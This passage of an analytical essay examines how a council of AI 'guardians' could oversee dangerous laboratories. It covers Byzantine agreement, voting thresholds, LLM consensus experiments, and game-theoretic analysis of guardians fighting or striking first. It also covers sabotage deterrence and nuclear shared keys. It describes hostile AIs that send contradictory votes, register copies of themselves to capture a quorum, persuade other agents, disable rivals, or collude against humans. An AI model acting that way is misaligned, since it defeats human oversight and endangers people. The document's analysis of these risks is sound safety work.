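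The rules must also define what a single guardian may pause. Missed threats become less likely if one guardian can pause a laboratory's work, but more likely if it can pause the other guardians' work, because a hostile guardian could delay every closure until it was too late. One guardian might reasonably be allowed to delay the destruction of a building, but it should not be able to stop the others from temporarily holding a shipment.

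### When delay is fatal

A threshold that works well when there is time to investigate may often fail in an emergency. Suppose a pathogen will leave the laboratory within a day, and each guardian has a 60 per cent chance of finishing its investigation by then. Each guardian's chance of approving a needed closure in time falls from 90 to 54 per cent. If silence counts as refusal, a majority rule then fails 43 per cent of the time, a four-of-five rule 76 per cent and a one-vote rule 2 per cent. When R is about 1, the best threshold falls from three votes to two.

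Guardians also decide faster if they review at the same time rather than one after another. If each review takes a day, a committee of five guardians working at once can all reach a verdict in a day, whereas a hierarchy of five, reviewing in turn, takes five days to approve anything. Sah and Stiglitz note that the time members spend talking to each other can cancel out the committee's advantage. Five members need twenty briefings if each has to brief the other four separately, but only five if everyone can listen at once.

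Counting only the votes that arrive in time would speed up decisions, but an attacker who disabled four guardians would leave the fifth to decide alone. Alternatively, any one guardian could immediately close a laboratory for a few days, with the closure lapsing unless three of the five confirm it. If everyone finishes investigating before it lapses, a needed closure will fail less than 3 per cent of the time, and a harmless laboratory will stay closed only 0.12 per cent of the time. The guardians could also agree in advance on a list of evidence that would justify immediate action, although an attacker who learned the list could avoid everything on it.

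No voting threshold works if the only way to stop the threat is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose the guardians have an hour to decide whether to destroy a building in a nuclear-armed state. Getting four of five votes would probably take too long, and requiring only one would let a single mistaken or hostile guardian start a war. It is better to make such decisions rarer. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that redundancy and protection systems are among the least effective and most costly ways of designing for safety, and that removing the hazard is usually better, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. If laboratories developed vaccines using strains that could not cause a pandemic, the guardians would face fewer of these decisions.

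## Reaching agreement when some guardians lie

The error rates for k-of-n rules apply only if the votes are counted correctly. Suppose five guardians vote on whether to close a laboratory and send their votes to one central computer, which orders the closure if at least three approve. An attacker who takes over that computer can announce any result, even if all five guardians are honest. Adding more guardians doesn't remove this single point of failure.

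The guardians could instead send their verdicts to one another and each do its own count. This works only if every guardian tells all the others the same thing. Suppose A and B vote to close the laboratory, and C and D vote against. E, which is hostile, tells A and B that it supports closure but tells C and D that it is opposed. A and B count three votes to two in favour, while C and D count three to two against. When A and B start to close the laboratory, C and D conclude that they are using force without authority. E's lie has brought the honest guardians into conflict, although none of them has made a mistake.

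### The Byzantine generals

A unit with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different units. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to trick them into a bad one.

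Lamport and colleagues reduce this to the problem of one commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If the generals can solve this problem, each can take a turn as commander to announce his vote, and every loyal general will end up with the same list of votes.

With three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

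| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 | "He said retreat" | "He said retreat" |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander's order to attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages, so he attacks too. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

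Larger groups face a similar limit. If a method let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members. Five guardians can therefore cope with only one liar, the same as four, and coping with two liars takes seven.

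Four generals can cope with one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what order they received and each follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same result. With more traitors, the lieutenants must also relay what others told them. For seven guardians and two liars, announcing all seven votes this way would take 1,092 messages, a trivial number for computers.

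### Why seven guardians need five votes

Many practical systems rely on overlapping groups instead. Suppose there are seven guardians, at most two of them hostile, and a decision becomes final only when five confirm it. Any two groups of five share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of those three are hostile, so at least one honest guardian belongs to both groups. An honest guardian never confirms two conflicting decisions, so the guardians cannot make final both a decision to close a laboratory and a decision to leave it open.

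The rule cannot require more than five votes, because the two hostile guardians may refuse to confirm anything. With six guardians, no number of votes works. The rule could require at most four, since two members might stay silent, but two groups of four might share only two members, both hostile.

These five votes confirm what the guardians decided, and the guardians who cast them need not all favour closure. If the guardians have agreed that four approvals out of seven are enough to close a laboratory, five guardians must confirm that four approved.

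deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, describe the best-known method of this kind, which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. One member acts as leader and proposes a result. The members tell each other what the leader sent them, and they commit to the result once enough of them have received the same one. If the leader lies or stops responding, the others replace it. The police who carry out closures could wait for the same instruction from three of the seven guardians, since at least one of the three must be honest. Somebody still has to count to three, but a device that does only that is much easier to inspect than a guardian.

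The required number of votes depends on the size of the group. In one example, deVadoss and Artzt would let five AI modules act after "3 (or 4)" approve, when one of the five may be faulty. Three approvals are not safe, because two groups of three might have only the faulty module in common, so five guardians would need four.

### Signatures and missing messages

Lying becomes harder if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge. The two lieutenants can then show each other the orders they received. If one is an order to attack and the other an order to retreat, and the commander signed both, they know he is the traitor and can follow a rule they chose in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures let the loyal generals agree no matter how many are traitors. Guardian E's trick would fail too, because the other four would find its signature on two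 contradictory votes.

But signatures cannot stop a hostile majority from winning a vote, and a guardian that stole another's signing key could vote in its name. The proof also assumes that members can tell when a message is not coming. Without that assumption, even a group that uses signatures needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f hostile ones. To tolerate two hostile members, a group of seven guardians has to proceed once five have answered, because the other two may be hostile and silent. If the missing two are instead honest but slow, two of the five that answered may be hostile, but the three honest ones would still outnumber them. A group of six would have to proceed after four answers, and two of those could come from hostile guardians, leaving a tie.

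Computer scientists distinguish between safety, meaning that honest members never reach conflicting decisions, and liveness, meaning that they eventually decide. A group that never decides anything is safe in this sense. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no fixed procedure can guarantee both if messages may take any length of time and even one member may stop working. This holds even if nobody lies and every message arrives intact, because the other members cannot tell whether a silent member has stopped or is only slow.

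The proof first shows that the members' initial votes do not always settle the result. Changing one member's vote at a time can turn a set of votes that leads to "yes" into one that leads to "no". If the votes always settled the result, one of these changes would reverse it. But the member whose vote changed might stop before telling anyone how it voted. The others would then have the same information in both cases and would have to make the same decision, so the votes cannot always settle the result.

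The second part shows that if the result is still open, any waiting message can arrive, perhaps after a few others, without settling it. If the network happens to deliver every message in this way, the members keep exchanging messages forever without reaching a decision.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching agreement in practice. Members can make some choices at random, so that the probability of never deciding is zero, or they can set time limits if messages normally arrive promptly. With Castro and Liskov's method, honest members never reach conflicting decisions, but progress may stall while the network is slow.

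An attacker who cannot forge a vote might still gain by slowing the network. If a laboratory stays open until the guardians decide, delay protects a weapons project. If it closes automatically after a day without a decision, an attacker can use delay to shut down vaccine research. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a deadlocked system could hand the decision to a human, which would help if there were time.

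### Proposals for AI

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, applies these ideas to advanced AI. A distributed ledger, or blockchain, is a record that many computers store and can extend only by agreement. Carlson proposes eleven safeguards, including licences for dangerous technology, verified identities and a permanent record of which components each AI uses. Carlson acknowledges that these safeguards do not seem to solve the problem of a singleton, and so adds a balance of power. Each generation would contain many competing AIs, perhaps 500, and the technology needed to build the next generation would stay locked until they agreed to release it.

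By the 3f + 1 rule, 500 AIs could tolerate up to 166 hostile ones. But Carlson defines a generation as a set of AIs that share a significant technological advance, and a flaw in that advance could affect all 500. The lock also fails if a developer outside the scheme invents the technology it protects, which would not require the 500 AIs' permission. Carlson points out that Newton and Leibniz invented calculus ten years apart, and that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

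deVadoss and Artzt propose something closer to a council of guardians. Several AI modules, preferably with different designs, hardware, training data and suppliers, would receive the same information and use a Byzantine agreement method to choose one action. Tolerating a single faulty module would take four modules and therefore about four times the computing power. They report no experiment, but others have since tested whether language models can reach agreement at all.

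### Language models that try to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of AI agents an easy task. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. In each round, they announced proposals with short justifications and then voted on whether to stop.

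In 600 runs without any liars, the groups reached a valid agreement only 41.6 per cent of the time. The success rate was 46.6 per cent for groups of four and 33.3 per cent for groups of sixteen. Agents based on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

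Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one hostile agent made agreement much less likely, although hostile agents, unlike E, had to send everyone the same message. The hostile agents rarely got a group to accept an invalid result. Most failed runs timed out, so they damaged liveness much more than safety.

A simple filter outside the models can help honest agents agree despite liars. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven liars. Without the filter, the agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no liars, one of ten with two and three of ten with four. The researchers then removed as many of the highest proposals, and as many of the lowest, as there were liars before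 the honest agents saw them. With this filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs with two liars and all ten with four. They also agreed in every run when the researchers set the filter for six liars but there were four, two or none.

The liars in this experiment were easy to remove because they pushed towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could choose numbers within the honest agents' range. Both studies used models far weaker than any guardian would be, so their success rates are weak evidence of what guardians could achieve. The filter's success suggests having AIs judge the laboratory and leaving the agreement to ordinary software that uses a proven method. But if all seven guardians ran the same software, one bug could affect them all.

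### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest members reach the same decision, but the decision may still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system whose computers all receive, and agree to use, the same meaningless reading from a faulty radar. Similarly, seven honest guardians could all receive the same forged DNA order and agree to close a harmless laboratory.

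Voting between computers also relies on working machines giving the same output for the same input, but honest guardians might not. One might interpret an equipment order as part of a weapons project while another interprets the same order as part of making a vaccine. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) adds that language models often change their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a group that agrees may soon disagree again.

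This weakens the protection against traitors. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can influence a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argue that neither choice could then be called bad. That may be reasonable for generals who disagree about tactics, but whether the laboratory is making a weapon is a question of fact, however evenly the honest guardians are divided. A hostile guardian would have the deciding vote in the cases where the evidence was hardest to read.

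An honest guardian that disagrees can also look like a faulty one. In one example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five AI modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one mistakes it for a person, and the car drives on. If the fifth module had been right, the car would still have driven on and hit the person. They also suggest isolating or restarting a module that the others keep outvoting. Doing this to guardians could remove the only one that had noticed something the rest missed.

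The guarantee also requires that no more than f members are faulty. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the mathematics does not require failures within that limit to be independent. But designers need independence, or something close to it, to justify their choice of f. Suppose each guardian has a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. The table shows the chance that hostile members exceed the limit, first if the guardians fail independently and then if there is also a 1 per cent chance that one shared flaw corrupts them all.

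| Guardians | Hostile members tolerated | Limit exceeded, independent failures | Limit exceeded, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 1.1% |

The risk in the last column cannot fall below 1 per cent, however many guardians there are. AI systems from different companies can share errors, so designers should estimate how many guardians might support the same wrong conclusion, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues.

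### Members that multiply

A hostile guardian might also exceed the limit on hostile members by adding copies of itself to the group. A group of seven can tolerate two hostile members. If one of the seven is hostile and registers two copies of itself, three of the nine members are hostile, and a group of nine can still tolerate only two. With twelve copies, it would hold 13 of 19 seats, enough to confirm any decision alone.

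Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It is especially easy for AIs because, as *Deliberative Curation* (2026) notes, creating another agent costs almost nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people.

Treating similar reports as one vote would not solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that identical reports may come from independent observations, and very different reports may all come from a single observation. For example, two honest guardians might separately test the air outside a laboratory and write the same sentence about it, while a liar could describe one invented sample in ten different ways.

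Guardians could more easily prevent copying by having a fixed number of seats, each tied to a particular laboratory and its hardware. A hostile guardian could still try to hack or persuade the occupants of the other seats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which a few compromised agents used confident arguments to move the other agents in a debate towards the attacker's conclusion. The guardians would also have to control the list of seats jointly, perhaps by requiring five of the seven to confirm any change. Anyone who could edit the list alone could choose who voted, and would have as much power as the central computer that counted the votes.

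## Whether several guardians would fight each other

Voting rules work only while the guardians accept the results. If a guardian keeps losing votes or suspects that the others have turned hostile, it may try to disable them, which would start the kind of war that a guardian was supposed to prevent.

### More guardians, more chances of a bad one

Each extra guardian adds another chance of getting a bad one. If each of five guardians has an independent 10 per cent chance of being bad, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is bad, but only a 0.86 per cent chance that a majority are. Five guardians are therefore about four times as dangerous as one if a single bad guardian can defeat the other four, but about a twelfth as dangerous if the majority always wins.

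One or two bad guardians among five would probably cause a catastrophe in some cases but not all. Suppose they do so with probability w, and a bad majority always does. The total risk is then 0.0086 + 0.401w, which equals the 10 per cent risk from a single guardian when w is about 23 per cent. So five guardians are safer than one only if the good ones prevent a bad minority from causing a catastrophe more than about 77 per cent of the time.

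Attackers might do better than this, because people die easily and nobody can restore them from a backup. A hostile AI might not have to kill many people, because threatening a few officials and their families could be enough to gain control. Assassins have killed four of the 45 people who have been president of the United States, although the government survived each time.

Building several guardians can also produce a good one that makes the others safer. If each of five laboratories has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to give an AI the right goals, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will find it. But the successful laboratory would have to share its valuable method with its competitors, and they would have to use it. This argument is strongest while AIs are still too weak for one bad system to be fatal.

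Developers could also reduce the risk by building one guardian first, inspecting it at length and using it to help make the others safe. Suppose each of five guardians would have a 10 per cent chance of being bad if built independently, but a good first guardian would cut that chance to 2 per cent for each of the other four. The chance of at least one bad guardian would then fall from 41 to 17 per cent. The drawback is that the first guardian would get a head start.

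### Attack, defence and a head start

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They examine how much a head start matters, and they tentatively think several would be safer. If only a tenth of AIs had good values, a single AI would probably be bad, but a large population would include some that took humanity's side. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. However, a long war between AIs could kill people who were not its targets.

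In their basic model, the leading AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, while the rival prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the rival started. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. If the rival is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. But if the attack takes only six days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader can strike before the rival has even begun to defend itself. A rival that can build defences as fast as the leader builds attacks will still lose, because it also has to make up the lag.

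Attackers may also have an advantage in computer security. If a guardian's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the attacker's flaw will still be open 99 per cent of the time. The defender gains the advantage only by finding and fixing nearly all the flaws, so guardians that invested heavily in security might be much safer from each other than ordinary computer systems are from attackers.

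Whether the leader attacks also depends on whether it expects to win. With more rivals, it has more defences to overcome. An attacker with a 70 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 24 per cent chance of beating all four, if the results are independent. The leader also may not know that it is ahead. An AI that might be behind could lose everything if it prepared an attack instead of a defence, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about which of them is ahead.

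The model optimistically treats a completed defence as protection against every later attack. It also covers only attacks on other AIs, whereas a hostile guardian could release a pathogen without first disabling any rivals. It mostly assumes that the AIs cannot make deals. If they can, keeping them uncertain about each other may be a mistake.

### Why rational powers go to war

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders do not agree in advance on roughly what the fighting would decide and spare themselves the cost. Suppose guardians A and B disagree about how to divide the world's computing power. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the total. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

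p − c_A and p + c_B

If A's chance of winning (p) is 0.6 and the damage from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the disputed resources for each side, any division that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent is better for both than war.

They may miss this range if each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904–05, Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan because its leaders did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to take its word, and Japan would have helped Russia prepare if it had explained how it planned to win. Guardians would have the same difficulty. If A named a flaw in B's computers to prove that it could break in, B would fix the flaw.

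Powers may also know each other's strength perfectly and still fail to agree, because neither can commit itself to keeping the agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish a broken promise. (Fearon mentions a third possible cause, disputes over things that nobody can divide, but finds it less convincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation.)

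These problems could affect well-meaning guardians too. Each might believe that its own judgement protected humanity best, and that a rival with more power would make fatal mistakes.

### Striking first

Suppose two equally strong guardians hold half of the world's computing power each, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the total. The winner would get the remaining 0.8 and the loser nothing. With even odds, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, which is less than the half it already has. But a guardian that wins with probability p by striking first gains from doing so if

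0.8p > 0.5

so striking pays if p is more than 62.5 per cent. If p is 65 per cent, each guardian would need at least 52 per cent of the computing power to prefer peace, and no division can give both of them that much. Each also knows that the other has the same temptation.

With five guardians in this calculation, each holds only a fifth of the total and has less to lose, so an attack that could win everything is worth trying if its chance of success is above 25 per cent (0.2 / 0.8). But the attacker has to beat four opponents. If the four contests are independent, it needs about a 71 per cent chance of winning each, compared with 62.5 per cent against a single rival. The extra guardians therefore make an attack less tempting, unless they share a flaw that would let the attacker disable them all at once. They could also act as the missing sheriff, because if one guardian attacked another,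 the other three could join forces against it, provided they survived the first blow.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 overestimated this advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable agreements, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war. Guardians might be an exception, since they could have only hours to decide whether to strike after learning of a new weapon.

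### How fast improvement makes promises worthless

A power that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can. Fearon explains that it may fear the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. This fear was one reason German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's military power was growing. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austrian interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise.

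Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power are what make such promises fail. If war destroys a fraction d of the total, and both sides care mainly about the long run, the declining side prefers to fight when

(shift in the chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

In the example of the two guardians, d is 0.2, so the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. Suppose A is about to improve itself, which will raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. B can expect 0.4 of the total if it fights now. If it waits, A could then expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting and would accept no less, which would leave B with 0.36. B therefore does better by attacking now. If the shift were only 20 points, B would keep 0.44 by waiting, and the guardians could stay at peace.

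States usually take years to gain or lose this much power, which gives them time to offer each other concessions. A guardian that can improve its own design might gain it in weeks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that the first country with superintelligence may become so strong that nobody could punish it for breaking earlier agreements. Its rivals might let it go ahead if it could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth, but it would have no way to guarantee this.

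A concession can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both would rather have avoided. A guardian might refuse to give up a data centre for the same reason, even if losing it would do the guardian much less harm than a war.

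### Sharing, inspection and stronger defences

A rising power can make itself less threatening by sharing whatever is making it stronger. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to remove the motive for a preventive war. If A gave its improved design to B before using it, each would still have an even chance of winning, and B would have no reason to attack. Bengio's network of laboratories relies on this kind of sharing. But A might hide its most important discovery, or B might be the bad guardian and use what it received. The method also works best when the guardians can share improvements in small steps, which a sudden breakthrough may not allow.

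Mutual inspection would make advances harder to hide. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which programs it runs, and inspectors inside could find out much more. According to AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, better information about who is ahead can also reduce racing, because rivals race hardest when the winner is uncertain.

This is the opposite of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to keep AIs uncertain about their positions. They recognise the conflict and explain that information prevents war by helping rivals reach agreements, so it doesn't help if rivals can't keep them. Inspection therefore makes most sense for guardians that can also enforce their agreements. Otherwise, one guardian may learn that it is falling behind, and another that it could win by attacking immediately. Inspectors may also learn where a rival is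 vulnerable, which would make a first strike more likely to succeed.

Stronger defences avoid this problem. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack, and a guardian could similarly keep working copies and spare computers in secret places. If striking first would normally win 65 per cent of the time, and the backups defeat a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 52 per cent and striking first is no longer worthwhile. But the same backups would protect a bad guardian from the others. A rival may also be unable to tell whether a guardian is hiding spare computers to survive an attack or to prepare one.

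### Deterrence by sabotage

Another approach is to keep advanced AI easy to damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. The paper is about states, but the logic would also apply to guardians that belonged to states. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and corrupting a model, then escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies.

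MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the sabotage comes before the harm and is meant to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They think it is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and most laboratories have poor security. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their successors without human help. This is the kind of rapid shift in power that makes promises worthless, and MAIM would be used to stop it before it happened.

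Critics raise several objections:

- **Visibility.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because states cannot easily observe each other's progress in AI. They might attack too early or too late.
- **Speed.** David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.
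- **Cost.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well continue and hope to escape.
- **Shared understanding.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and somebody may always have missed the message.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that clear warnings, inspections and gradual escalation would make the situation less volatile. On the objection about cost, they reply that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it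 down. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that racing raises the risk of escalation, but expects any such deterrence to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is somewhat more hopeful. It says stability depends on how well each side can see and sabotage the other's projects, and suggests that states could improve both.

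Sabotaging a guardian would also damage the system that protects people. Losing one of five guardians might be tolerable, but if they were easy to sabotage, terrorists and hostile AIs could do it too, just as they could use an off-switch. Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with stronger defences. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but a guardian needs protection to survive a first strike. The threat of sabotage may therefore be more suitable before guardians exist than once people depend on them.

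### An international body with several off-switches

States could combine sabotage with central control by putting most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few closely monitored facilities. An international body would run the facilities, develop AI there and cut off the computing power of any member that broke the rules. Member states would keep their own ways to stop the body, such as letting about 30 per cent of members, acting together, switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a single powerful state could destroy a facility with missiles. The facilities would be built far from cities to limit deaths from such an attack.

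This multi-sovereign form of deterrence tries to solve the commitment problem by making promises enforceable. A member could not suddenly pull ahead, because it would not control enough chips. With ten members, any three could stop a dangerous project, so eight would have to cooperate to protect it. If somebody captured the international body itself, its members could still act against it.

But three hostile members could also switch off all the guardians just before an attack. A small group of facilities would be an obvious target, and a flaw in the off-switches might affect every chip. The plan also assumes that dangerous AI needs many chips that are easy to count. If better algorithms let a state train a powerful AI on a few hidden machines, the members that obeyed the rules would be at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret bioweapons programme after signing the treaty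 that banned such weapons, so hidden violations are a serious possibility.

Setting up the arrangement may be the most dangerous part. A state that is ahead in AI has the most to lose by handing over its chips. If others threatened to attack its data centres unless it joined, they could start the war that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

### Whether AIs would bargain better than states

All these remedies assume that guardians would find it as hard to trust each other as states do. But advanced AIs might check promises in ways that people cannot. A neutral inspector, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, could tell two guardians how likely each was to keep an agreement without revealing their weaknesses, or the guardians could jointly build a system to carry out the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two other possibilities: better lie detection for political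 leaders, and a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see no reason for a weaker AI to make concessions to a stronger one unless designers give AIs a basic drive to tell the truth and keep their word. Without that drive, the stronger AI could accept the concessions and still gain by attacking, though large gains from trade might persuade it not to attack. Greater skill at making binding promises would also create a risk for people, because guardians could use it to cooperate against humans.

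Researchers could test the hopeful view with AIs from rival companies. They could tell each AI its own strength privately, let the AIs divide something valuable, and allow either to strike first. They could compare how often AIs and people fight in this game, with and without a way to inspect each other. They should secretly instruct some of the AIs to cheat and see whether the others notice. They should also consider the interests of people who have no say in the bargaining, so that a deal at those people's expense does not count as a success.

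Halfway through some of the games, one side should suddenly become strong enough to win easily. If agreements last only while the two sides are equally strong, the experiment would support keeping guardians equally strong. If agreements also last after one side pulls ahead, and the stronger AI could have gained by breaking them, that would be evidence that AIs can keep agreements when the balance of power shifts, a problem states have not solved.

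## Shared keys over catastrophic weapons

An off-switch shared by several states or guardians needs some mechanism to stop one of them from using it alone. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and have usually responded by dividing the means of firing a weapon among several people.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and never otherwise. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that the two aims conflict. A state that wants to be certain of retaliating after a surprise attack may have to accept a greater risk of unauthorised use. The guardians face the same trade-off when they decide how many of them must agree.

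The most common safeguard is the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to cooperate in any step involving a nuclear weapon. They may have to make two movements at the same time or enter separate parts of a code. In other versions, one person acts while another verifies, or two chains of command send separate orders for the launcher and the warhead.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. The US president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike. The two-person rule divides the ability among the officers who would carry out the order, but it doesn't give them a vote on whether the strike is wise. Most shared keys therefore protect a single decision-maker from disobedience. A council of guardians should instead keep one decision-maker's mistakes from harming people.

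### Two governments, two keys

Britain and the United States came closer to sharing the decision itself. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States supplied 60 Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from bases in England, and the two governments were to decide jointly whether to launch them. As Twigge and Scott (2000) describe in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, American officers had custody of the warheads, and each side received orders through its own chain of command. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key.

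The demand for speed soon weakened this separation. Preparing the missiles would take 24 to 57 hours if the warheads stayed in storage, but 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only a day's warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the allies decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. The US Secretary of State received a complaint that America's only real control was now its possession of one of the keys.

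The American key was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault in all the missiles. Twigge and Scott think the British veto was almost impossible to override, because only one American took part in each launch, but that British crews might have found a way to arm the warheads themselves. Two sides can formally share the keys equally and still have unequal control.

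The arrangement also depended on the key-holders being able to reach their superiors. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, recalled that nobody at the Air Ministry or the US Strategic Air Command answered his calls during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact with both. Britain retired the last Thors in August 1963.

### Coded locks

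American control was weaker elsewhere in Europe. Eric Schlosser, in an article republished by Common Dreams (2014), writes that members of Congress who visited NATO bases in December 1960 found foreign troops guarding and handling American nuclear weapons. At one base, German pilots sat in planes carrying American bombs, and the only obstacle to an unauthorised take-off was one American with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them.

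These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

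- stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without permission. Fully deterring troops would require weapons that destroyed themselves if somebody tried to get around the lock.

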